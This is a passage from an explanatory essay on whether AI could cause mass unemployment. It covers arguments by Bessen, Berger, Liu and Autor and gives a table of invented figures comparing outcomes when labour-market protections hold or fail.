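Bessen replied in 2018 that speed alone does not determine the outcome, because faster progress creates jobs faster if demand is elastic and machines do only part of the work. This is correct, but faster progress also shortens the time before people have enough of the product. In the invented village, total work grows as the price of cloth falls from 8 dollars to 5, then shrinks as the price falls further. If the price fell from 8 dollars to 1 within a year, the villagers would hardly notice the growth. Bessen limited his argument to the next 10 or 20 years, which end between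 2028 and 2038, because markets might fill up and AI might learn to do whole jobs. AI can do much more now than when he wrote that.

Another reply is that the changes will not all come at once. Guy Berger, who writes about the US labour market, expects individual jobs to change quickly but at different times, with the whole process taking years and probably decades. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026), he was reasonably confident that AI would not cause unemployment on the scale of 2009–2013 for a longer period. He still expects many workers to go through painful changes, and warns readers not to trust confident predictions, including his own. His view fits the evidence so far, since the measured effects of AI have mostly been on hiring. It is less secure as a forecast, because a single AI model can improve at many kinds of work at once.

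#### Breadth

Farm workers could move to factories, and their children to offices, because the machines that took over farm work could not do factory or office work. AI may be able to do mental work in almost every industry, which would leave displaced workers with fewer kinds of jobs to move to.

Liu and colleagues found that inventions before 1980 mostly affected manual work and later ones increasingly affected mental work. Tasks that involve dealing with people had little exposure to these inventions throughout, and employment did not fall when the exposure of these tasks rose. Using a model of the coming years, they predict that AI will shift demand towards jobs that need less education, pay less and employ more men, the reverse of the twentieth-century pattern.

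This suggests that displaced office workers could find other work, but that many would have to take a pay cut. The prediction is only about which jobs gain relative to others, so it doesn't estimate how many jobs there will be. It also assumes that AI will mainly take over mental tasks that need little experience, which may underestimate later systems.

Berger responds to forecasts of very fast growth combined with mass unemployment by asking what all the extra output would be for. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites some models in which the economy could grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 to 40 percent of valuable tasks. Somebody would have to buy what it produced, and if people spent their new income on care, teaching or live entertainment, that would create jobs. But in Restrepo's model, more computing power drives growth, so owners could instead spend much of their income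 on building more of it. Because of this possibility, Berger's argument weakens the forecast but does not refute it.

#### New tasks

The best argument that AI is different from earlier automation is that it might also learn the new tasks. A solar electrician's skills were valuable partly because few people and no machines had them. If AI could learn each new specialty as soon as it appeared, new work would no longer make up for the jobs lost to automation.

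*Organizing Intelligence* includes a small example in which some human workers specialise in particular tasks and others coordinate the work of people and AI. Coordinating AI is the sort of new job that optimists expect. When AI gets better at coordination in the model, some of the coordinators become unemployed, although all the specialists keep their jobs.

Much new work has come from new demand rather than from a lack of machines. MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* reports that government spending on research and manufacturing during the Second World War created a huge amount of new work. David Autor, who led the research, says that new specialisations follow wherever people make new investments. That has been true for as long as there are records, but throughout that time only people could learn a new specialisation.

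Early evidence from software is mixed. Berger notes that software developers' share of US employment rose in the year to October 2026, even though AI had changed their work more than most. But an AI coding assistant has led large firms to hire fewer junior programmers, so the occupation can become harder to enter even as it grows.

### What would happen if several protections failed together

The effects of these protections multiply together, so mass unemployment is much more likely if several of them fail at once. The two cases below use invented figures for a country the size of the United States, and both start with 50 million people in jobs exposed to a new technology.

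| | Most protections hold | Most protections fail |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their work that machines can do | 30% | 90% |
| Equivalent number of jobs | 15 million | 45 million |
| Share of this work that firms automate | Half, over ten years | All, over three years |
| Jobs lost after new demand | 5 million (new demand restores a third) | 45 million (new demand restores none) |
| Share of cuts made through retirement and less hiring | Half | One-tenth |
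| Workers displaced per year | 250,000 | 13.5 million |
| Average search for a new job | 3 months | 12 months |
| Extra unemployed people at any moment | About 60,000 | 13.5 million |

In the second case, the technology would leave about 8 percent of the labour force unemployed, on top of people out of work for other reasons. People whom firms never hired and who found no other work would add to both totals.

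Knowing only that 50 million jobs are exposed is not enough to tell these cases apart. The second requires an extraordinary change in just three years. If firms took 30 years and the other figures in that column stayed the same, the technology would displace 1.35 million people a year and add about 0.8 percentage points to the unemployment rate.
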